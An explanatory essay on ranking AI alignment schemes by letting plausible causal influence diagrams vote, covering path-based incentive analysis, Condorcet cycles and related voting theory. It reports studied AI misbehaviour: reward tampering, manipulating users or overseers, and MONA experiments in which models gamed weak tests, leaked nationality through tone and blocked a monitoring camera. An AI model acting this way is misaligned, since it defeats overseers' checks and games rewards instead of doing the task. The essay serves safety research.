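# Ranking AI alignment schemes by letting plausible causal graphs vote

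## What does it mean to let causal graphs vote on alignment schemes?

An alignment scheme is a way of building or training an AI system so that it does what people intend. In reward modeling, for example, people give feedback on a system's behavior, a second model learns from that feedback to predict what they would approve of, and the system then trains on the second model's scores. Researchers have proposed many such schemes, and one way to compare them is by what each gives the system a reason to do. A system that earns reward by pleasing its overseers, for instance, has a reason to do good work and may also have a reason to hide bad work. Researchers can use causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, to find such reasons before anyone builds the system.

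People disagree about which causal graph is right, and often nobody can yet tell. A scheme can look safe on one graph and dangerous on another, so each plausible graph may yield its own ranking of the schemes from safest to least safe. Someone who has to pick a scheme would want a single ranking that takes all of these into account. An election can combine many rankings into one, so it is natural to treat each graph as a voter and see whether voting theory helps. A graph's "ballot" is the ranking that a person works out from it.

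### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. A chain of arrows should lead from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside the system could change Y. Leaving out an arrow is therefore also a claim about what affects what.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for what brings the agent reward. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave once training has made it good at collecting reward. Circles mark chance nodes, which are the ordinary variables of the environment. Squares mark decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and diamonds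 mark utility nodes, whose total the agent tries to maximize. Arrows into a decision node, usually dotted, are called information links. They show what the agent can observe when it chooses, and its choice can depend only on those observations and on randomness.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) begins with the standard illustration, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with numerical rewards. For example, a robot might be learning to clean a room. At the first step the room is in some state S₁ (where the dirt and the robot are), the robot takes an action A₁, and it gets a reward R₁ that depends on how clean the room is. In the diagram S₁ is a circle, A₁ a square and R₁ a diamond. Solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to the next state, S₂, which depends on both, and from S₁ to R₁. A dotted link runs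 from S₁ to A₁ because the robot sees the room before it acts. The pattern repeats until the task ends.

This diagram has no links from older states to the current action. That is right for a robot that already knows how its actions change the room and how the reward depends on the room, since the past then adds nothing useful. For a robot that still has to learn these things, past rewards are evidence, and Everitt and colleagues add links from them to later actions. (The formal definition that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2021 is stricter and allows no arrows out of a utility node.)

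For safety, the interesting part of a causal graph is its paths. If a path runs from a decision through some variable to a reward, the agent may have a reason to influence that variable, which people may want it to leave alone. The method assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently. According to the 2019 paper, errors from limited reasoning and failures on inputs designed to fool the system hardly show up in such an analysis. Ranking schemes by their diagrams therefore compares only their incentives, and a scheme could rank well and still fail for other reasons.

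Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications to reward tampering, in which a system modifies its own reward function, and to recommender systems that might polarize their users. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues used them to study how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. They proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

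### Why one scheme has several defensible diagrams

After the basic case, the 2019 paper diagrams many of the prominent schemes of its day, including reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching that person act. The diagrams make differences between the schemes easy to see. For example, the person's preferences affect the rewards directly in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but only through the feedback in reward modeling. Everitt and colleagues compare the schemes this way but do not rank them.

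They also explain that whoever draws a diagram has some freedom in how to draw it. An accurate diagram must get right which variables affect which, and which variables become independent once the values of others are known. But a modeler can still split one variable into several or combine several into one. For example, the robot's room can be a single node, or the dirt and the furniture can each have their own. Splitting variables adds detail but makes the big picture harder to see.

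A modeler can also leave variables out. To keep their diagram of reward modeling simple, Everitt and colleagues omit the reward model itself and let the feedback affect the rewards directly. They could not have omitted the human preferences, because the feedback people give at different times is correlated through those preferences, and without a node for them the diagram would not explain the correlation.

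Whoever draws the graph must also decide what counts as an agent. In recursive reward modeling, systems from earlier rounds of training help train later ones. Everitt and colleagues treat the earlier systems as part of the process that produces feedback, because they found that drawing each one as an agent with its own decisions and rewards complicated the diagram without adding much insight.

What a modeler leaves out of a diagram can matter a great deal. Friedl and colleagues remark that diagrams often leave implicit the developers, or whatever mechanism they use to evaluate the system. They include the evaluator in two versions of their diagram, and it observes the truth in only one of them. The version with the truth hidden shows that the system may learn to give the answers the evaluator would believe, a danger that is easy to miss when the diagram has no evaluator.

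Some of these choices are only about how to draw the diagram, while others involve a disagreement about facts, and the cleaning robot shows how similar the two can be. The basic diagram treats the reward function, the rule that turns the state of the room into a number, as fixed. In reality, a physical device computes that number, and the robot might be able to interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues therefore offer a second diagram, in which the reward function has its own node at every step and can change. This adds a path from the robot's action through the reward function to the reward, which gives the robot an incentive to tamper with the device instead of cleaning.

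These two diagrams can be read as disagreeing about whether the robot can alter the device, or as agreeing on the facts, with the first diagram grouping the device with the rest of the room. The choice of reading affects the vote because each voter is a causal hypothesis, a plausible account of which variables in the world affect which. If the diagrams disagree, they are two hypotheses and get one vote each, but if they are two drawings of the same hypothesis, counting both would count that hypothesis twice.

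Published diagrams do not always make clear which hypothesis they represent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that modelers often assume a causal model without much justification. Their example is a 2021 proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Everitt and colleagues concluded from their diagram that the recommender would then have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If it comes from data on how past users behaved, as is common in practice, then the way people react to recommendations affects the predicted clicks, and the recommender adapts to those reactions. They grant that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different sort of user model in mind. But the diagram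 fits both sorts, and the scheme looks safe with only one of them.

Their remedy is to find the graph by experiment, which means changing how some part of the world works, telling the system about the change, and seeing whether its behavior adapts. Where such tests are easy to run, for instance in a software simulation, they are surely better than a vote. Much of a graph may be undisputed anyway, since many of the causal relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. The open questions are more likely to concern the world around the agent, such as whether the robot could ever reach the device. If the system does not exist yet, somebody may have to choose a scheme before any experiment can answer these questions.

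### Voters, ballots and rules

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting methods in eighteenth-century France, and to the twentieth-century economist Kenneth Arrow.

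The basic vocabulary is small. Each voter submits a ballot, which ranks the candidates from best to worst. The full list of ballots, one for each voter, is the profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any admissible profile into one overall ranking. Two such procedures matter most here:

- Pairwise majority takes the candidates two at a time and puts one above the other if more ballots do so than do the reverse.
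- The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate below it on each ballot, and ranks the candidates by their total points.

Three ballots might rank candidates A, B and C in the orders A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. By pairwise majority, A beats B by two ballots to one and C by three to none, and B beats C by two to one, so the result is A, B, C. The Borda count gives the same result, with 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points for A, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 for B and 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for C. The two methods can disagree on other ballots, because pairwise majority uses only which of two candidates is higher on each ballot, while the Borda count also depends on how many others are ranked between them.

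The voters do not have to be people. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, points out that each race in the Formula 1 championship acts as a voter, because it ranks the drivers and the championship awards points by position. Philosophers have applied Arrow's work to choosing between scientific theories, combining different kinds of evidence, and making decisions under uncertainty about what is morally right.

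There are also recent examples in AI research on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to rank AI models on public leaderboards. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats performance metrics, such as accuracy and running time, as voters and the AI models as candidates. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) does the same with test datasets as the voters.

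### From leaderboards to causal graphs

The same translation works for causal graphs:

| In an election | On an AI leaderboard | Among causal graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Metric or dataset | Causal hypothesis |
| Candidate | AI model | Alignment scheme |
| Ballot | Order of the models by score | Ranking of the schemes by the safety of their incentives |
| Election result | Leaderboard | Robust ranking of the schemes |

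The voter has to be a causal hypothesis about the surrounding world rather than a single causal influence diagram, because a diagram of one scheme, such as reward modeling, contains no information about its rivals. Inserting each scheme in turn into the same hypothesis produces one diagram per scheme. These diagrams can be compared because they all rest on the same assumptions about the world.

Most of the pieces of this framing come from published work: the diagrams, their use in comparing schemes, the voting rules, and the practice of treating things other than people as voters. Two related lines of research come close to the whole framing. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies voting theory to alignment, but its voters are the people who give feedback, and they disagree about what an AI system should do, whereas causal hypotheses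 differ over what affects what, which is a question of fact. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) builds on 2014 work by Bradley and colleagues, who asked how to merge several experts' causal models into one and proved an impossibility theorem about it. This second line of research produces a graph rather than a ranking of schemes.

Nobody seems to have published work on the remaining step, in which rival causal hypotheses rank alignment schemes and an aggregation rule combines the rankings. This step applies existing theory, which may not fit the new use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the plausibility of Arrow's theorem outside elections depends on how plausible its conditions are in each new case.

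A robust ranking would be a single order of the schemes that takes every plausible hypothesis into account. It may be impossible, since Arrow proved that with three or more candidates no aggregation rule can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. It may be possible but arbitrary, if several reasonable rules give different rankings with no good reason to prefer one, or if the result changes with the number of near-identical hypotheses listed. Or it may be attainable, because plausible hypotheses about real schemes are not a random collection and may rank the schemes similarly enough for sensible rules to converge. Much depends on what the ballots look like, and therefore on how a single causal hypothesis orders the schemes.

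## How does one causal graph rank several schemes?

To work out one causal hypothesis's ballot, a person combines each scheme with the hypothesis, lists the harmful incentives that each resulting diagram permits, and ranks the schemes by comparing the lists. Researchers have a good tool for finding the incentives, but the other steps are less settled, and the choices made in them can change the ballot.

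### Joining a scheme to a shared world

Each voting graph is a hypothesis about the world that all the schemes share, so it has to include every variable that any scheme uses and every variable that people want the agent to leave alone. Each scheme then adds what the agent decides, what it can observe, and which variables determine its reward.

Published comparisons of two schemes already work this way. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) compares rewarding a content recommender for actual clicks with rewarding it for predicted clicks. The two diagrams model the same world, in which posts influence the user's opinions, and differ only in the source of the reward.

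Some schemes also change the world around the agent. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to run a question-answering system. In the standard way, people read the answer and the system earns reward if the answer proves right. The system may then gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may flee and make the prediction true. The alternative is a counterfactual oracle, which flips a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, a machine later scores the answer against the truth and nobody reads it, so the scheme removes the arrow from the answer to the world. A hypothesis must therefore describe what would happen under each scheme, including such changes.

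### Finding the incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it has a reason to influence X because doing so raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues made this precise in 2021. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing that maximizes its expected reward. Now imagine that X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other decision d, while the other effects of the agent's actual decision stayed as they were. Write U for the agent's total reward and U(X_d) for its reward in the imagined case. The incentive exists if, for some observation o and some d, every optimal policy gives

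E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In other words, it matters to the agent's reward how its decision affects X.

Checking this directly requires a full set of probabilities, which people rarely have. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone is enough to answer a slightly weaker question. A diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagrams, for example, a path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the actual clicks, but no such path runs to the predicted clicks.

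To prove this, first suppose that no such path exists. Then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so the imagined change to X leaves the reward the same. Now suppose that a path does exist, each variable along it copies the one before, and all other variables are zero. The reward then equals the decision, which is 0 or 1, so the agent picks 1. If X had behaved as if the agent had picked 0, the reward would have been 0, so the agent has an incentive on X.

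The word "admits" matters because this second half of the proof shows only that, when the path exists, some set of probabilities consistent with the graph produces the incentive. The real probabilities may not be among them, so graphs can overestimate incentives, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek, which says that when a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, almost all probability distributions make them do so, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives. Even so, an incentive that exists may be tiny, and Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that graphs do not help people compare the strength of different incentives.

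A missing path is firmer evidence, but it doesn't show that X is safe. An agent with no incentive to influence X may still damage it as a side effect of pursuing its reward. Carey and colleagues add that a missing incentive means little if another variable acts as a proxy for X. For example, predicted clicks may be a proxy for real clicks when the user model is built from data on past users.

The ranking also depends on how an incentive is defined. The 2019 paper on question-answering systems used intervention incentives, which cover anything the agent would benefit from controlling, whether or not it can. Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. When the coin lands tails, the counterfactual oracle would benefit from controlling the world, but its answer goes unread and cannot affect the world. In that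 case, it does better than the standard system only under the narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. This concept is the better basis for a graph's vote because it concerns what the agent might actually do.

### Two graphs that fit the same facts

Observation may not settle which graph is right before the vote. The appendix to the 2021 paper gives two diagrams of the same situation, one with an arrow from X to the reward and one without. Whatever policy the agent follows, both diagrams give the same probabilities for everything anyone could observe, but only the diagram with the arrow admits an instrumental control incentive on X.

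For example, suppose flattering reports always make an overseer fonder of an AI system and always raise the system's score. The fondness may raise the score, in which case the system has a reason to cultivate it. Or the flattery may raise the score directly, without the fondness having any effect. Records of the reports, the fondness and the scores would look the same in both cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to change the overseer's fondness by other means and see whether the scores changed.

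Everitt and colleagues do not treat the two diagrams as equally good, because the one without the arrow is wrong if X affects the reward. But people who have only watched the system cannot tell which diagram is wrong, so both remain plausible until someone runs the experiment.

### A published comparison: MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the path criterion to compare two real training methods on one graph. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behavior its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the system takes early actions that make high reward possible later, for instance by disabling a sensor and then exploiting the lack of monitoring.

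Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains it to choose each action only for the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

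Suppose a task has T steps and the system is at step i. Farquhar and colleagues proved that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has control incentives on every state and reward from step i to step T, because a path runs from the action to the current state, from there to each later state, and from each state to its reward. Under MONA, later rewards do not count toward the objective for this action, so paths to them create no incentive. Incentives remain only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. If the incentives on future states are the harmful ones, MONA ranks above ordinary reinforcement learning.

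The result depends on which incentives count as harmful. A system trained with MONA still has a reason to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a bad action sound promising. If ordinary reinforcement learning uses no approval score, each method has an incentive that the other lacks. But in the experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback, so ordinary reinforcement learning had all of MONA's incentives plus others.

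It also depends on the causal assumption that the approval does not respond to the action's observed results. If the overseer waits to see what happens, a path runs from the action through later states to the approval, and the incentives on those states return. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, overseers predict whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In the least safe, they play out the whole task in the real environment and score the result, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Different hypotheses about how overseers behave could therefore give different ballots, one ranking MONA first and another tying it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

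Three experiments support the ranking:

- **Writing code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. Under MONA it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
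- **Reviewing loans.** The same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one case it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the score under MONA hardly moved.
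- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent did not.

The researchers also tested approval that depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and they used the outcome as the approval. Nationality again influenced the decisions, as the graph predicts.

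These experiments are small, using two-step tasks and a toy world that the researchers designed to make reward hacking possible. They suggest that a path in a graph can predict what a trained system learns to do, but they don't show that MONA is the better scheme overall. MONA doesn't address reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns the right outputs. It may also reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good, and a ballot based on incentives doesn't count that loss.

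### From a list of incentives to a ballot

Neither the path criterion nor the papers behind it include a rule for turning incentives into a ranking. At least three rules are possible, and all of them require first deciding which variables the agent should leave alone.

The most cautious way to rank schemes is set inclusion. One scheme ranks above another if its harmful incentives are a proper subset of the other's, meaning that the other scheme has all of them and at least one more. If two schemes have the same harmful incentives, they tie. If each has a harmful incentive that the other lacks, set inclusion leaves them unranked, which differs from a tie because it doesn't imply that the schemes are equally good. Many voting rules can handle ties, but they usually need a ballot that compares every pair.

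Unranked pairs become more common as the number of harmful variables grows. With two such variables there are four possible lists, and set inclusion ranks five of the six pairs. With five variables it ranks about 43% of the pairs, and with ten about 11%. It may rank a larger share of pairs of real schemes, since their lists are not random.

Counting harmful incentives avoids unranked pairs, but it makes the ballot depend on how the modeler drew the graph. Suppose one scheme has a harmful incentive only on the overseer's preferences and another has one only on the wider world, so they tie. If the modeler splits the wider world into two nodes, the economy and the environment, and the second scheme has harmful incentives on both, it now loses even though the schemes and the world are the same.

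Weighting assigns each incentive a number for how bad it would be and adds up the numbers. It can rank any two schemes, and a modeler who splits a variable can also split its weight. But the graph does not supply the weights, and the size of a harm raises further questions, discussed later. If one scheme's list of incentives is a proper subset of another's, it has the lower total under any weights that are positive and the same for every scheme. If neither list contains the other, which scheme has the lower total depends on the weights. Set inclusion therefore keeps exactly the comparisons that don't depend on the weights.

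The proviso matters because an incentive may be much stronger under one scheme than under another. A scheme with one strong incentive to manipulate its overseer could be more dangerous than a scheme with two weak incentives, one of which is also to manipulate the overseer. Set inclusion would wrongly rank the first scheme as safer. It needs fewer judgments than the alternatives, but it still assumes that adding an incentive makes a scheme worse and that shared incentives are about equally strong.

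Weights would probably have to come from experts, who could also skip the graphs and rank the schemes directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some evidence on how far such experts agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall agreement did not improve, at 49%, but it was 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after the discussion.

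Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated agreement on these pairs at 77%. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about how well a technique would work.

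The proposals were for individual research projects, so the figures may not carry over to alignment schemes. Still, the figures suggest that experts agree fairly well when one option seems clearly better and hardly at all otherwise. Deriving ballots from graphs at least shows why people disagree. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who start from the same graph arrive at the same ballot.

### Three schemes and three hypotheses

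An example shows the whole procedure. Its schemes are simplified, its hypotheses are invented, and its arrows are chosen so that set inclusion alone gives a complete ranking under each hypothesis.

An AI system writes market forecasts for an overseer at a pension fund. Its decision is what to write. The forecasts can change the overseer's preferences, P, and they can change the wider world, W, since investors may act on them. People want the system to forecast well without manipulating either, so incentives on P and W count as harmful. The schemes differ in where the reward comes from:

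- **Scheme R** uses a feedback record, F, in which reviewers rate the forecasts. It is loosely based on reward modeling.
- **Scheme M** uses the overseer's approval, J, and is loosely based on MONA.
- **Scheme Q** uses a later outcome, L, which is a score that evaluators give the system after some time has passed. It resembles the standard question-answering system.

All three hypotheses have arrows from the decision to P and W. They also have arrows from the decision directly to F, J and L, because better forecasts earn better ratings, approval and scores. Without these direct arrows, some schemes would give the system no reason to do its job. The hypotheses differ only in how P and W affect F, J and L.

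Under hypothesis h₁, reviewers follow a fixed checklist, so neither P nor W affects the feedback record. The overseer approves whatever suits their preferences, so P has an arrow to J. The later score depends on what the markets did and which forecasts the overseer chooses to count, so W and P both have arrows to L.

Under h₂, the overseer has to apply a strict written standard, and nothing the system does to P or W can change the approval. The later score depends only on the markets. The reviewers have no checklist, and both the overseer's preferences and the markets affect their ratings.

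Under h₃, the evaluators test the system's methods on sealed historical data, so neither P nor W affects the later score. The reviewers follow the overseer's judgment. The overseer judges by preference but also waits to see how the markets react, so the graph has an arrow from W to J. MONA's assumption about approval rules out this kind of arrow.

The path criterion gives each scheme's harmful incentives. Under h₁, for example, no path runs through P or W to F, so R has none. One path runs from the decision through P to J, so M has an incentive on P. Paths run through both P and W to L, so Q has an incentive on each.

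| Hypothesis | Arrows that differ | R | M | Q | Ballot, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | P→J, P→L, W→L | none | P | P and W | R, M, Q |
| h₂ | W→L, P→F, W→F | P and W | none | W | M, Q, R |
| h₃ | P→F, P→J, W→J | P | P and W | none | Q, R, M |

Small changes to the arrows would change this ranking. If h₁ had no arrow from P to L, Q would have an incentive only on W and M would have one only on P, so set inclusion could not rank Q against M. If h₁ had an extra arrow from P to F, R and M would tie.

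Under each of the current hypotheses, one scheme has no harmful incentives, another has one, and the third has that same one plus another. Counting the harmful incentives therefore produces the same three ballots as adding up their weights, provided the weights are positive and stay the same across schemes. The ballots form a majority cycle only because the hypotheses differ about what affects what.

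## Can a majority of graphs rank the schemes in a circle?

Yes, and the pension-fund example does it. Its ballots were R, M, Q under h₁, then M, Q, R under h₂, and Q, R, M under h₃. Taking the schemes two at a time gives:

| Pair | Safer under h₁ | Safer under h₂ | Safer under h₃ | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and M | R | M | R | R, by 2 to 1 |
| M and Q | M | M | Q | M, by 2 to 1 |
| Q and R | R | Q | Q | Q, by 2 to 1 |

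So R is above M, M is above Q, and Q is above R. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. Each ballot is a consistent ranking, but a different pair of hypotheses makes up each majority, and no single ranking can match all three majorities. There is also no Condorcet winner, which is a scheme that beats every other scheme by pairwise majority. A developer who started with R and followed the majority would switch to Q, then to M, and then back to R.

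This cycle doesn't depend on how the incentives were weighed, because every ballot came from set inclusion. Giving the hypotheses unequal votes does little to prevent it either. Both h₁ and h₃ rank R above M, so R loses to M only if h₂ has more than half of the total weight. The same goes for the other two pairs. Someone who gives h₁ a weight of 45% and splits the rest evenly between the others still gets the cycle.

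The Borda count gives all three schemes three points here, so they tie. It never produces a cycle, but its order for two schemes can depend on a third.

### How much disagreement a cycle needs

A cycle needs at least three different ballots. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof for ballots without ties. Suppose majorities put A over B, B over C and C over A. More than half of the ballots put A over B, and more than half put B over C, so at least one ballot does both and ranks them A, B, C. By the same reasoning, some ballot ranks them B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B.

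A cycle can form only if people disagree about at least two arrows. If they disagree about only one, there are only two graphs and at most two ballots, which cannot produce a cycle.

Two disputed arrows can be enough to produce a cycle, because one arrow may open several paths at once. Suppose that with neither arrow in place, R has no harmful incentives, M has one, and Q has that one plus another. The ballot is R, M, Q. The first arrow gives R both of those incentives and a third, so R drops to last place and the ballot becomes M, Q, R. Adding the second arrow gives M all three and a fourth, so the ballot becomes Q, R, M. If the plausible graphs are the one with neither arrow, the one with only the first, and the one with both, then a majority ranks R above M, a majority ranks M above Q, and a majority ranks Q above R.

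People disagree about more in the running example, where all six possible arrows from P and W to F, J and L are in dispute and any two of the hypotheses share only one of these arrows. Six uncertain arrows allow 64 graphs. Set inclusion gives a complete ranking without ties in 12 of them, two for each possible order of the schemes. If all 12 had a vote, every pair of schemes would tie six to six. The cycle therefore depends on which three graphs people find plausible, and another three could give a clear ranking.

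Three schemes can't form a cycle if every hypothesis ranks one pair of them the same way. Suppose R is safer than M under every hypothesis, and Q is the third scheme. A cycle with R above M would require a ballot that ranks M first, Q second and R third, but every ballot ranks R above M. A cycle in the other direction would require a majority for M over R, which is impossible for the same reason.

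Settling one question about the world can have the same effect. Suppose an audit shows that the reviewers follow a fixed checklist, so neither P nor W has an arrow to F. R then has no harmful incentives under any hypothesis. It ties with M under h₂ and ranks above M under the other two hypotheses. It ties with Q under h₃ and ranks above Q under the other two. M still beats Q by two to one, so the majority ranking is R, M, Q.

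Large majorities also rule out cycles. A single ballot can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle of three schemes, so the three majorities contain at most two-thirds of the ballots on average. The running example is at this limit. If more than two-thirds of the ballots agree about every pair, no three schemes can form a cycle. Longer cycles are also impossible, because when no pair ties, some three of the schemes in a longer cycle always form a cycle themselves.

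### Dice, pies and "probably safer"

Unlike "taller than", "safer in most graphs" does not always produce a ranking. If the graphs are equally likely, it means "probably safer", and comparisons of that kind can go in a circle.

The best-known examples are nontransitive dice. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, trace their fame to a 1970 magazine column by Martin Gardner about four dice that Bradley Efron had invented. The faces are:

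- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Die A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two times out of three. Whichever die one player picks, the other can pick one that will probably beat it. No four dice can form a cycle with higher odds.

The dice land independently, whereas a single causal hypothesis determines how safe all the schemes are. The schemes can still form a circle, as the running example shows. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, point out that one person weighing risky options can also rank them in a circle. They conclude that circular choices can be justified. Even if they are right, a developer can't tell from a circle which scheme to build.

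The statistician Colin Blyth published a related set of paradoxes in 1972. Cherry's *Apple Pie Paradox* works through one that Blyth presented in a talk that year. A diner rates pies from 1 to 6. Apple always gets a 3. Blueberry gets a 1 51% of the time and a 5 the other 49%. Cherry pie gets a 2 56% of the time, a 4 22% of the time and a 6 the other 22%. The ratings are independent.

When the pies are compared two at a time, apple beats blueberry 51% of the time, apple beats cherry 56%, and cherry beats blueberry about 62%. That gives the order apple, cherry, blueberry. But when all three are compared at once, the order reverses, with blueberry the best 38% of the time, cherry 33% and apple 29%. The average ratings give a third order, with cherry at 3.32, apple at 3.00 and blueberry at 2.96.

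There is no cycle here, but the same thing can happen with graphs. A scheme with one mild incentive under every hypothesis is like the apple pie. It could beat each rival in most graphs and still be the safest in very few of them. Pairwise majorities would rank it first, while counting first places would rank it last. Neither method accounts for how much safer one scheme is than another.

### Any pattern of majorities is possible

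More schemes allow more complicated circles. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that however someone picks a winner for each pair of candidates, some set of ballots produces those majorities.

The proof constructs two ballots for each pair of candidates. If A is supposed to beat B, the first ballot ranks A, B and then everyone else in some order. The second ranks everyone else in the reverse order, followed by A, B. With three candidates, the ballots are A, B, C and C, A, B. Both put A over B, and they cancel out on every other pair, so the full set of ballots gives every pair its chosen winner. With m candidates this takes m(m − 1) ballots, or 20 for five candidates.

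In principle, causal hypotheses can supply all of these ballots. Suppose each scheme has its own source of reward, and there are enough variables that the agent should leave alone. A hypothesis can then produce any desired order by giving the first scheme no harmful incentives, the second one, the third that same incentive plus another, and so on. So for any pattern of majorities, some collection of graphs produces it, though people might not find those graphs plausible.

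### How likely is a cycle?

The usual starting assumption is that the ballots are independent and every order is equally likely. Each ballot can rank three schemes in 6 orders, so three ballots can turn out in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only if the ballots are the three in the running example or the three that form the opposite circle. Each set can be arranged in six ways, so 12 of the 216 cases, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle.

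With many voters, the chance of a circle rises to about 8.8%. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives this figure by describing each ballot with three answers, each +1 for yes or −1 for no: is R above M, is M above Q, and is Q above R? Three yeses or three noes would be a circle, so the other six combinations match the six possible rankings.

Let X, Y and Z be the majority's answers to the three questions, with an odd number of voters so that there are no ties. The majorities form a cycle exactly when X, Y and Z are all equal, so

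P(cycle) = ¼ (1 + E[XY] + E[YZ] + E[XZ]),

where E stands for the average over all random profiles. The formula works because 1 + XY + YZ + XZ is 4 when the answers are all equal and 0 otherwise.

On a single random ballot, the product of any two answers averages −1/3, since a yes to one question makes a yes to another less likely. With many ballots, any two of the majority's answers behave approximately like the signs of two normal variables with correlation −1/3, and the product of those signs averages 1 − 2 arccos(−1/3)/π, or about −0.216. Substituting this value for each of the three pairs in the formula gives 1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π), or about 0.088.

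More options make cycles much more common. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated that three random ballots fail to give a consistent majority ranking 5.6% of the time with three candidates, 32% with five and 86% with nine.

Close contests also make a circle more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that when every pair of k options is nearly tied and there are many voters, the chance of a consistent ranking approaches k!/2^(k(k−1)/2). That is the chance if a coin toss settled each pairwise contest, because k! of the 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible outcomes form a ranking. The chance is 75% with three options but only about 12% with five. Near-ties may matter for alignment schemes, because people are most likely to resort to a vote when the plausible graphs split almost evenly.

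Still, ballots from plausible graphs are neither random nor independent. Suppose five graphs share 30 arrows and differ on three. The shared arrows create the same paths in each, so some incentives are the same on every ballot. If those incentives are enough to put one scheme above another on every ballot, no cycle of three schemes can include both, although a longer cycle could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from random voting can make cycles much rarer. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections.

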